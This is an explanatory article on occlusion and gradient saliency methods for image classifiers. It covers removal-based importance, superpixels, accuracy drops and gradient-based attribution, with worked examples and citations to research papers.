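# Occlusion and gradient saliency: two ways to measure which parts of an image a classifier relies on

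## What it means for part of an image to be important to a classifier

Occlusion and gradient saliency are two methods for estimating which parts of a picture an image classifier relies on. Occlusion hides part of the picture and records how the classifier's output changes. Gradient saliency uses calculus to calculate how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. People use both to check whether a classifier that labels a photograph correctly relies on the object or on something else in the frame. The two methods can give different answers for the same photograph, partly because "importance" can mean several distinct quantities.

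### What a classifier computes

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for its red, green and blue values. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and gives a score to each class in a fixed list. A typical example is the network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It takes in 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and passes them through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The last layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers to make the outputs match the labels of some 1.3 million example pictures. Running the model once on one image is called a forward pass.

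The raw output for a class is its score, which may be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, converts the scores S into probabilities P that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here c is the class of interest and the sum runs over all classes k. In an invented example, a classifier with only three classes gives a photograph of a beagle in its owner's arms scores of 6 for "beagle", 5 for "basset" and 3 for "sweatshirt". Softmax gives the beagle a probability of 0.71. If a change to the picture lowers the basset score from 5 to 3 and leaves the other scores alone, the beagle's probability rises to 0.91, although the evidence for a beagle has not changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to suit a chosen class. They used scores instead of probabilities because a probability can rise when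 only the rival classes' scores fall. Many later authors also use the score before softmax, but some use the probability, and the same change to an image can affect the two differently.

The gradient of the beagle score is the list of its derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the score changes with one number in the input. If raising the red value of one pixel on the beagle's ear by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the derivative there is about 0.2. The rate holds only for small changes, because the score of a deep network is a highly nonlinear function of its input.

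An attribution method assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution to one chosen output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write these contributions as a list with one entry per input value. Arranged in the shape of the picture, the entries form an attribution map. Most software draws the map as a heatmap, often with red for pixels that support the class and blue for pixels that count against it. Each map is specific to one class, so in the photograph of the beagle and its owner, the maps for "beagle" and "sweatshirt" may look nothing alike.

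### Three meanings of importance

One meaning is sensitivity, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. It is written ∂S_c/∂x_i, where x_i is one input value. In the photograph, the sensitivity to a pixel on the ear is how steeply the beagle score would rise or fall if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Sensitivity involves removing nothing from the picture, and it describes the score only for photographs that a person could hardly tell from the original.

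Loss on removal is a different quantity. Choose a region R of the image x, such as the owner's hands, and compare the score with and without it:

S_c(x) − S_c(x without R)

The score drop is how far the beagle score falls when the hands are hidden. The network accepts only complete grids of pixels, so something has to replace the missing ones, and researchers disagree about what to use. Another measure, the accuracy drop, is how many fewer pictures in a set the classifier gets right when the region is hidden in all of them.

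Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how much sensitivity and loss can differ. In it, an investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns more in the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000, so removing the first would reduce the total far more. Ancona and colleagues conclude that measuring sensitivity and measuring loss are different tasks, which converge only when the model is linear. Even in their linear example, the rankings agree only after each derivative is multiplied by the amount invested. In a deep network, that multiplication gives at best an approximation of the loss.

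The remaining meaning, label information, does not refer to any particular classifier. It is how much a region could tell the best possible model about the right answer. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) put this into a formula in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, where they call it universal predictive power:

v(R) = (lowest average loss of a constant guess) − (lowest average loss of any model that sees only R)

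"Loss" here is the penalty for wrong predictions. With cross-entropy, the usual penalty in training classifiers, v(R) equals the mutual information between the region and the label, which is how much seeing the region reduces uncertainty about the label. Covert and colleagues also describe a model-based version, which measures what a particular model gets from the same features. For the photograph, this mutual information reflects how well an ideal guesser could tell from the owner's hands alone that the picture shows a beagle. The formula suits tables of data, where each feature is always in the same column. Hands can appear anywhere in a photograph, so experimenters first have to mark where things are.

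In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) tested how well a network could classify images from their backgrounds alone. They blacked out the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the objects in ImageNet. AlexNet, trained on ordinary photographs, classified 3.83 per cent of the resulting images correctly. The same architecture reached 14.41 per cent when the objects were also removed from its training images. Random guessing gives 0.1 per cent. The backgrounds therefore held a good deal of label information that the ordinary network did not extract, though part of the gap may arise because its training images had no large black rectangles. The 14.41 per cent figure probably underestimates the information in the backgrounds, since a stronger network might extract more from the same pixels, although the outline of each rectangle also reveals the object's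 proportions. When Zhu and colleagues merged the classes into 127 broader ones, volunteers classified 18.36 per cent of the backgrounds correctly, compared with 41.65 per cent for the network trained on backgrounds.

Newer work supports this. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), models trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11 per cent. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced the objects with plausible scenery and tested existing models that had no special training on backgrounds. Six representative models averaged 13.3 per cent accuracy over the usual 1,000 classes. Placing the objects on plain or noisy backdrops instead lowered the models' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Current classifiers therefore rely mainly on the object and partly on its surroundings.

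A classifier could plausibly use the owner's hands as evidence for the label "beagle". In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and averages the results, which shows how much each patch contributed. For the class "tench", a large fish, the strongest patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. The fingers carried information about the label, and the model used it. Hands also carry some information about a dog's breed, because people pick up small dogs more often than large ones, but a given classifier may or may not have learned to use it.

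*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough measure of how much a face like the owner's matters. It found at least one human face in 17 per cent of ImageNet pictures, although only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people. The study covered the faces with the dataset's average colour, then trained and tested networks on the covered pictures. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. Because the networks could learn to classify without faces, the drop reflects the information faces add to the rest of the picture, not how much one already trained model relies on them. A face might be quite informative alone but add nothing when the dog is visible beside it. The drop is also averaged over all the pictures, most of which contain no face. If accuracy on those didn't change, a one-point drop overall would mean a drop of about six points on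 the pictures with faces.

Which meaning matters depends on what someone wants to learn. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) contrasts an engineer who checks a model with a scientist who studies a disease through genetic data. If two genes carry the same information, the scientist should regard them as equally important, but the engineer cares only about the one the model uses. Likewise, someone debugging the beagle classifier needs sensitivity or loss on removal, while someone studying how people photograph their dogs needs label information.

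It is easy to confuse what the model uses with what the picture shows, because there is no known correct attribution map to check against. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a photograph of a dog guarding a book, which a network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent. A gradient map highlights the dog and also some areas around the book. The map may have revealed that the network oddly relies on those areas, or the map may be wrong, and looking at the picture cannot settle which. A map that highlighted only the dog would look better without being any more faithful to what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a map has meaning only relative to the choices behind it, such as what counts as the absence of a feature. They cite a comparison of six methods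 on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Regions and superpixels

Loss on removal and label information both apply to a region of the image, so the regions must be chosen first. The simplest way is to cut the image into square patches. The main alternative is to use superpixels, which are connected groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Xiaofeng Ren, who introduced superpixels with Jitendra Malik in 2003, explains on his web page *Superpixel* that the pixel grid is a by-product of digital imaging, and that a few hundred visually uniform pieces describe a scene more naturally than hundreds of thousands of pixels. Superpixels also preserve most of the outlines in an image. When images of 240 by 160 pixels were divided into 200 superpixels, the borders passed within two pixels of about 90 per cent of the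 hand-drawn outlines.

The most popular algorithm is SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering, which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues first described in a technical report of 2010, *SLIC Superpixels*. The user picks the number of superpixels, K. With N pixels in the image, each superpixel should cover about N/K of them, and SLIC starts from K centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/K). (This S is a distance and has nothing to do with the class score.) A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has N = 50,176, so K = 49 gives superpixels of 1,024 pixels and a spacing of 32. The algorithm shifts each centre slightly, to the calmest spot in the 3 by 3 pixels around it, so that no centre starts on an edge. Every pixel then joins the nearest centre within reach, where "nearest" combines colour and position. In the version that the same group published as *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art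 Superpixel Methods* (2011), the distance is

D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m² )

with d_c the difference in colour, d_s the distance in pixels and m a weight that the user can set. A large m produces compact, almost square pieces; a small m lets them follow the edges in the picture more tightly, at the price of ragged shapes. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the assignment starts over. Ten rounds are enough for most images, after which a clean-up step hands stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

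SLIC divides the picture into numbered tiles. On the photograph of the beagle, one tile might cover a dark ear and stop where the ear stops, while others divide the owner's sleeve among them. SLIC does not recognize objects, however, so tan fur against a tan sleeve may end up in a single tile, and a face with white and brown markings will probably be split into several. Giraud and Clément (2024), in *Superpixel Segmentation*, call the whole task ill-posed because the pieces must follow the content of the image and also be regular in size and shape, and there is no agreed definition of "regular". These two demands conflict on a thin object such as a dog's lead. Recent methods based on deep networks follow whole objects better but tend to give up regularity.

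### Two papers of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus published occlusion maps in November 2013. They moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to find out whether their network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. One of their test pictures contains several objects and resembles the photograph of the beagle and its owner. The strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class was sensitive to covering the dog. In December, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps, which show the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and take a single backward pass through the network to compute. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to other classifiers in 2010.

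## The case for removal: importance is what the model loses when a region is hidden

Supporters of removal define importance by loss. To find out whether a classifier relies on the beagle's ear, they hide the ear and measure the score drop, which has the general form

f(x) − f(x without G)

Here f is the output being studied, either a class score or a probability, and G is any group of pixels, from one small square to several superpixels. A positive drop means the region supported the class, while a negative drop means the output rose when the region was hidden, so the region counted against the class. Unlike a derivative, the drop measures the effect of a visible change to the image, and anyone with the model can check it by repeating the experiment.

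### A grey square moving across the picture

Zeiler and Fergus move a grey square across the image and record the network's probability for the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map where low values mark the regions the network relied on. Bau (2024) notes in *Salience Maps* that this brute-force method takes hundreds of runs for a single photograph, because each position needs its own run of the network.

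The same runs produced two more maps. One shows the most probable label for each position of the square. A photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball kept the label "pomeranian" for most positions, but the label changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. The probabilities alone would have shown that the face mattered, but not which label would replace "pomeranian" when it was hidden.

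The other map tracks the activity of the feature inside the network that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. In a photograph of a car, that feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. Supporters of removal see this as a reason to measure the output itself, since looking only at the strongest internal response would have picked out the wrong part of the car.

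Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects and not just using their surroundings. They showed three pictures, which is weak evidence for a claim about a network with 1,000 classes, though the later experiments with backgrounds support the same conclusion. Bau recalls that the maps surprised people because it was far from clear that a dog classifier would depend on such a small part of the picture.

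In a lesser-known experiment in the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of the face in each and checked whether the network's internal features changed in the same direction from dog to dog. Their measure of disagreement in the fifth layer was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose. As a control, they hid random parts of the dogs, which gave 0.107, so covering an eye had a more consistent effect than covering a random part. In the seventh layer the difference nearly disappeared (about 0.069 against 0.073 for random parts).

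### One superpixel at a time

A square of fixed size often covers parts of different things, such as half an ear and a piece of sleeve. Leave-one-out over superpixels instead divides the picture into superpixels, hides them one at a time and records how much the score drops each time. Wei, Chang and colleagues, in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, used SLIC to cut each picture into 200 superpixels. To hide a superpixel, they painted it a single colour, drawn at random in proportion to how common the colour was in the picture, and ran the classifier. They did this ten times for each superpixel and subtracted the average probability from the original one.

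One of Wei and colleagues' pictures shows a macaw, which the classifier labelled correctly with a probability of 0.9974. Their map shows the long tail as support for the label and the body as evidence against it. They explain that the body does less to distinguish a macaw from other birds. That would account for little or no drop in the probability when the body is hidden, but painting over part of the body raised it. The rise could be no more than 0.0026, and the colours on the map are strong because its logarithmic scale stretches differences near certainty.

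Wei and colleagues also let a user select several superpixels and hide them together, so the user can measure the importance of a nameable part of the picture. In a photograph of two ships with the label "pirate ship", hiding the hull lowered the label's probability more than hiding the mast did, and hiding some other parts raised it slightly.

### Averaging over what might have been there

Prediction difference analysis gives the expression "f(x without G)" a precise meaning: the prediction without a region is the average prediction over everything the region might have contained. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the method in 2008, and Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to deep image classifiers. In symbols,

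p(c | x without G) = Σ_g p(g | x without G) · p(c | x without G, g)

where g runs over the possible contents of the region, and each counts in proportion to how likely it is given the rest of the picture. In an invented example, the visible part of the beagle suggests a floppy ear with probability 0.8 and a pricked ear with probability 0.2. If the classifier gives "beagle" 0.70 with a floppy ear and 0.20 with a pricked one, the prediction without the ear is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60. With the real ear in place it was 0.71, so the ear is worth 0.11.

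Nobody can list everything that could appear in a hidden region, so these methods sample replacements. The 2008 version ignored the rest of the input and drew replacement values according to their overall frequency. This is crude for photographs, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Zintgraf and colleagues hid patches of 10 by 10 pixels and drew each replacement from a statistical model of patches, given the strip of pixels around the hidden patch. They took ten draws for each patch, moved on to an overlapping patch, and gave every pixel the average result of the patches that contained it.

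A patch now scores highly only if it affects the prediction and its contents cannot be predicted from its neighbours. In a photograph of a saxophone, sampling without regard to the neighbours marked many easily predictable pixels as important, while sampling that took them into account produced a map closer to the object. But even a plain stretch of fur that the classifier relies on heavily will score low if the sampling model can predict it from the fur next to it.

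Prediction difference analysis usually reports the change on the logarithmic scale behind the macaw's strong colours, called the weight of evidence:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without G), where odds(p) = p / (1 − p)

On a base-2 log-odds scale, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 counts as 3.5 units, because the odds fall from 99 to 9. An equal fall from 0.55 to 0.46 counts as 0.5. Whether this is sensible depends on the use. Moving a nearly certain classifier does take more evidence, but a large weight of evidence can correspond to a change in probability too small to matter.

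Here too, maps of the score and maps of the probability can differ, because they measure different quantities. Zintgraf and colleagues tested a picture of elephants for which the three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. Maps of changes in the scores before softmax looked much alike for the three kinds, since the same features mark any elephant. The probability maps differed, and the ears stood out as the feature that decided between the three. In another picture, of a cockatoo, the face supported the label, but parts of the body counted against it, most likely because the network took them as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf".

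### Three choices that define a removal method

By 2020, dozens of methods hid or scrambled part of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 of them differ in only three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the effects.

A removal technique turns the classifier f, which needs a complete image, into a function F(x_S) that accepts any subset S of the regions. F must equal f when every region is present, and its output must not depend on what the hidden regions contain. Blurring fails the second requirement because a blurred mountain is still recognisable.

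The behaviour can be the output for one picture, the penalty for a wrong prediction on that picture, or the average penalty over a whole dataset. Whichever it is, it gives a number u(S) for every subset of regions. A picture with 49 superpixels has 2⁴⁹ subsets, some 563 trillion, so a method needs a way to condense them. The simplest summary compares the complete set D with the set that lacks one region:

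a_i = u(D) − u(D without i)

If u is the output for a single picture, this is the same score drop as before. LIME, RISE and Shapley values instead summarise the effects of removing many combinations of regions. The methods below all remove one feature at a time and differ only in the other two choices.

| Method | How it removes a feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero or grey | Output for one example |
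| Prediction difference analysis | Averages over likely values, given the rest | Output for one example |
| Permutation test | Replaces it with values from other examples | Average loss over a dataset |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Trains a new model without it | Average loss over a dataset |

Because the choices are independent, researchers can combine them in new ways, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new combinations. Saying "we used occlusion" therefore does not fully describe an experiment. Two people who hide the same region of the same picture can report different importance scores because one filled it with grey and the other with plausible fur, or because one measured the probability and the other the loss.

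Covert and colleagues trace the common idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who called it the method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and an effect occurs in one case but not the other, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. People think in a similar way when they explain an accident by imagining the day without one of its events. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual.

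A classifier suits Mill's method unusually well because an experimenter can run the same network, with the same weights, on two pictures that are identical outside the region. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly treats the prediction difference as the causal effect of a feature on the prediction. The weakness is that covering the owner's hands with grey both removes the hands and adds a grey patch, so a fall in the score could come from either change.

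Hiding a region can show only what causes the model's output. If hiding the hands lowers the beagle score, the hands helped to produce the score, but they did not make the dog a beagle. Covert and colleagues stress this distinction because a model's inputs and the true label can be correlated for reasons that no experiment on the model will uncover.

### From one picture to a set of pictures

A score drop describes one photograph. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier will more often want to know how many extra mistakes it would make without a certain kind of evidence. The accuracy drop measures this as the fall in the share of pictures classified correctly. In the framework above, it is the effect on the average loss over a dataset, where the loss is one for each wrong label and zero for each right one.

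A classifier is either right or wrong about a single picture, so an accuracy between 0 and 1 requires a set of pictures. Superpixel 17 may cover an ear in one photograph and a piece of road in the next, so hiding it in every picture would be meaningless. Researchers have found three ways to define the same region across pictures.

If images line up, the same coordinates mean the same thing in each, so a region can be hidden at the same fixed position in all of them. Holiday photos rarely line up, but software can warp brain scans onto a common template. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* describes moving a cube of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) through the scans of 100 people, setting its contents to zero and recording the change in balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

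Occlusion can also hide regions defined by an anatomical atlas instead of cubes. In *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) hid one brain area at a time and averaged the fall in probability over patients. The middle temporal gyrus, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's, received 29.7 per cent of the total relevance. It received 12.1 per cent when they slid a large cube through the same scans and 6.1 per cent on a gradient map, though it ranked first with all three methods. Rieke and colleagues considered the atlas a natural choice for brains, but warned that hiding one area at a time left almost no relevance outside the temporal lobe.

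In *An Explainable MRI-Conditioned Generative Framework for Gene-Feature Representations in Alzheimer's Disease* (October 2026), Huang, Shihab and colleagues used an atlas of 110 brain regions to measure how much hiding each region lowered the network's AUC in two groups of people. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person (0.5 is chance). In the larger group, hiding the left cerebral white matter lowered the AUC most, by 0.018. In the smaller group, it caused the second-largest drop, 0.082, after the right cerebral white matter at 0.098. The agreement between the groups is encouraging, but the smaller one had only 89 scans for this analysis. Cerebral white matter is also one of the largest structures in the brain, and ranking regions by raw drop favours large ones.

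**Each picture's top region.** An attribution method scores the regions of each picture, and the experimenter hides the highest-scoring one, which might be an ear in one photograph and a wheel in another. This shows how much a classifier depends on its best single piece of evidence in each picture, but not what that evidence is. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) extended the method to a whole sequence, removing regions from most to least relevant or in the reverse order. If the ranking is good, removing the least relevant regions first should leave the class information nearly intact for many steps.

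**Labelled kinds of region.** People or software mark every instance of a category, such as the background, the face or the lungs, and the experimenter hides them all. This method can answer the most concrete questions, but someone has to think of the category and pay for the labels. *Mitral regurgitation detection and central/eccentric classification using transformer‐based deep learning* describes a network that detects a leaking heart valve in ultrasound recordings. The network's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.69 as masks covered up to 30 per cent of the colour Doppler region, which shows blood flow.

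Backgrounds are the most studied category. *Noise or Signal* cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. On nine broad classes, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 96.2 per cent on the originals, 82.3 per cent with same-class backgrounds and 76.3 per cent with random ones. The 6-point difference between the two edited sets is a better estimate of how much the class information in the background contributed to this network's accuracy than the 20-point drop from the originals, which includes the damage done by cutting and pasting. Across the networks trained on the full ImageNet, the difference between the edited sets ranged from 6 to 14 points.

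### How much would a random region cost?

Covering any part of a picture can lower accuracy, and a large cover lowers it more than a small one. The usual control is to hide a random region of equal area in each picture and subtract the resulting drop from the one being measured.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly. It labels 560 correctly when the top-ranked region of every image is hidden, and 740 when a random region of equal area is hidden instead.

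- Hiding the top region: 80 − 56 = 24 points
- Hiding a random region: 80 − 74 = 6 points
- Excess over the control: 24 − 6 = 18 points

The 24-point drop is a net figure, because hiding a distracting object can also correct a wrong label. Perhaps 250 correct labels became wrong and 10 wrong ones became right. With those counts, the standard error of the drop is about 1.4 points, so a second sample of 1,000 images would probably give a similar result.

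The 18 points also need careful interpretation. Random regions sometimes overlap the dog, so the 6 points include some lost evidence as well as the disturbance from the cover, and it is wise to average over several random regions per image. Selection can also inflate the result. If someone tries 49 regions in each image and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's performance most, that region will produce a larger drop than a random one even if the differences between regions are largely accidents of the fill-in. Ranking the regions with one fill-in and measuring the accuracy drop with another reduces this advantage.

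*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) used the control to check masks that people had drawn over the parts of each picture they saw as evidence for its label. The classifier recognises kinds of photographic composition. Hiding the masked parts, by blurring them or filling them with the mean colour, lowered the class score much more than hiding random areas of the same size. The paper also counted how many predictions fell below the threshold for assigning a label, a measure similar to an accuracy drop. Masks that covered too much, or the entire image, could produce still larger drops, so a large drop alone doesn't prove that a mask marks the right region.

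### Shuffling and retraining

Statisticians measured importance over whole datasets long before anyone covered parts of photographs with grey squares. In permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, the experimenter shuffles the values of one feature among the examples and measures how much worse the model performs. Each value is still realistic but now belongs to the wrong example. Huang and colleagues used permutation importance for the genetic half of their study, where every person had a value for each of 500 genes, and occlusion for the scans.

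Photographs have no such columns, but some experiments on images do something similar. Pasting objects onto random backgrounds in effect shuffles the backgrounds among the pictures. Zintgraf and colleagues compared ways of filling a patch, including copying the patch at the same position from other images, which is permutation applied to a single picture.

Retraining answers a different question, as it did in the experiment that covered the faces in ImageNet. In leave-one-covariate-out, the experimenter deletes a feature from the training data, trains a new model and compares its performance with that of the original. With cross-entropy as the loss and ideal models in both cases, the difference equals

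I(Y; X_D) − I(Y; X_D without G) = I(Y; X_G | X_D without G)

which is the information that the region adds about the label Y once the rest of the picture is known. It can be zero for a region on which the original model relied completely, provided that another part of the picture carries the same information. Retraining once for each of 200 superpixels in each photograph is out of the question, but retraining once for a labelled category is feasible.

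*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses retraining in a case where the right answer is almost obvious. Its models predict the surface area of a particular fold of the cortex from a brain scan, after a statistical correction of the target. For the left gyrus rectus, the model explained 41 per cent of the variation between people. When it was retrained with that region set to zero, it explained 0 per cent, so the rest of the brain could not make up for the missing region.

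In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays, using full images, images without the lungs and images with only the lungs, and then tested each network on every version. With the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC for pneumonia was still 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray. So the area outside the lungs contained information about the diagnosis. The networks trained on full images had also learned to use that information, since for every condition they did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs.

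Retraining alone could not have established the last point, and hiding the lungs from a finished network could not have shown how much evidence remained for a network trained without them. Some of that evidence may be legitimate, since fluid around the lungs can show outside the mask and an enlarged heart lies largely outside it. For photographs of the eye, Sourget and colleagues found that networks recognised glaucoma best from the optic disc, as a doctor would hope. The AUC was 0.68 with the full image, 0.78 when networks were trained and tested on the disc alone, and 0.58 without the disc.

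### Losses that accuracy does not register

Hiding a region lowers accuracy only if another class's score overtakes the correct one's. In the example of the beagle in its owner's arms, the beagle score of 6 was only 1 ahead of "basset". Suppose that hiding an ear lowers the beagle score by 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The probability of "beagle" falls from 0.71 to 0.49, but the label is still "beagle", so accuracy does not drop. If the score falls by 1.1 instead, the probability is 0.44 and the picture counts as an error. Two almost equal losses of evidence thus have different effects on accuracy, while a picture whose correct class leads by 5 could lose 4 points from that class's score with no effect on accuracy.

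An accuracy drop therefore depends on how many pictures were already close calls, as well as on how much the region matters. A very confident classifier can keep its accuracy when a region is hidden, even if its scores depend heavily on that region. The average loss reflects changes in the scores, and so does the AUC when their order changes. In Huang and colleagues' smaller group, the scan-reading network had an AUC of 0.75 on a final test set of 22 people, but at its decision threshold it labelled all 22 as healthy. If hiding a region had lowered every patient's score, the AUC might have fallen, but no label would have changed.

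Both measures come from the same runs, so they are easy to report together. The score drop measures how far the score falls when a region is hidden, and the accuracy drop measures how often that change alters the classifier's decision. Neither requires access to the model's weights or derivatives. Wei and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of removal, because people who use a classifier often cannot obtain its exact parameters. Someone testing a commercial system through its public interface can measure the accuracy drop using only the predicted labels, and can also measure the score drop if the system returns scores.

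## The case for gradients: importance is how the score responds to small changes

Someone who has the network's weights can measure importance without hiding any of the image, because one backward pass gives the derivative of the beagle score with respect to every input value. Defenders of gradients consider this a cleaner measurement than removal. The gradient is computed on the unaltered photograph, so nobody has to choose a fill-in, a patch size or a way to divide the picture.

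The derivatives also predict the effect of any small change d to the image:

S_c(x + d) ≈ S_c(x) + Σ_i d_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

One list of derivatives lets us estimate the effect of any combination of small changes, while a removal experiment measures only the effect of hiding a particular region. Suppose 1,000 input values each have a derivative of 0.2, like the red value on the beagle's ear. Lowering them all by 0.01 should lower the beagle score by about 2, and "basset", which trailed by 1, would overtake it if its own score did not change. Ancona and colleagues give this as a practical use of sensitivity. Attackers use it to make adversarial images, which look unchanged to a person but receive a different label.

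In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that two networks that give the same output for every possible input should also get the same attributions. Such networks have the same gradients, however differently their layers work. Some other methods, which pass the score back layer by layer under their own rules, can give the two networks different maps. Occlusion also treats the networks alike, so this argument favours gradients over those methods but not over occlusion.

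### From a linear model to a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a model so simple that its weights show how much each pixel matters:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as one long list of numbers, w holds one weight for each number, and b is a constant. The size of a weight shows how strongly its pixel influences the score. A deep network has no such list of weights, but near a particular image I₀ its score is close to that of a linear model. The first-order Taylor expansion gives that model:

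S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Collecting the constants into b = S_c(I₀) − w · I₀ gives the form w · I + b again. The derivatives therefore serve as the weights, but only for images close to I₀.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes w. It starts at the class score and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Most of these networks contain ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. During backpropagation, a ReLU passes the derivative on if z was positive and replaces it with zero if z was negative.

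Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues take their absolute values and keep the largest, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give the pixel a saliency of 0.5. A small change to a pixel with high saliency can affect the score a great deal. Because the sign is discarded, the map can't separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. But the sign is hard to interpret in a photograph. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a white ball on a dark background, which would have positive gradients, and a dark ball on a bright background, which would have negative ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball".

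Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to enter a contest in locating objects. They treated the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30 per cent as samples of the background, then used a colour segmentation program to extend the object from there. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had learned from marked object locations. The gradients of a network trained only on labels therefore contain much information about where the object is, though this alone does not establish that the maps show which pixels the classifier relies on.

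Gradients and occlusion sometimes identify the same region as important. In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret applies both to a photograph of a labrador. Hiding the head lowers the labrador score most, and the pixels around the head also have high gradients.

### When gradient times input equals removal

Multiplying each derivative by its input, the step that reconciled the two rankings in the investment example, is a method in its own right called gradient times input:

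a_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

In a linear model this equals the score drop exactly, provided that the fill-in is zero. Take S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.25, where the score is 2. Gradient times input gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score to 0.5, a drop of 1.5. Setting x₂ to zero raises it to 2.5, a drop of −0.5. Setting both to zero leaves 1, and the drop of 1 is the sum of the two attributions. For a whole region G the same reasoning gives

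S_c(x) − S_c(x without G) = Σ_(i in G) w_i x_i

If the fill-in is r instead of zero, x_i − r_i replaces each x_i. The meaning of zero also depends on how the images were prepared. Simonyan and colleagues centred their training images on zero, so for their network zero represented the average colour rather than black.

The equality fails once the score bends. If f(x) = x² and x = 3, the derivative is 6 and gradient times input is 18, but setting x to zero costs only 9. The Taylor expansion accounts for the difference:

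f(x) − f(0) = x · f′(x) − ½ x² · f″(x) + … = 18 − 9 = 9

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves the general version for single inputs: the score drop from removing an input is the sum of its first-order term and all the higher-order terms that involve it alone, while gradient times input keeps only the first-order term. Ancona and colleagues describe the same drop as the input multiplied by the score's average derivative as that input goes to zero. In the example, the input and the average derivative are both 3, so the drop is 9. Gradient times input uses the derivative at the starting point, so it comes close to the drop only where the derivative hardly changes as the input goes to zero. That may hold for one pixel, but there is little reason to expect it for a superpixel of a thousand pixels.

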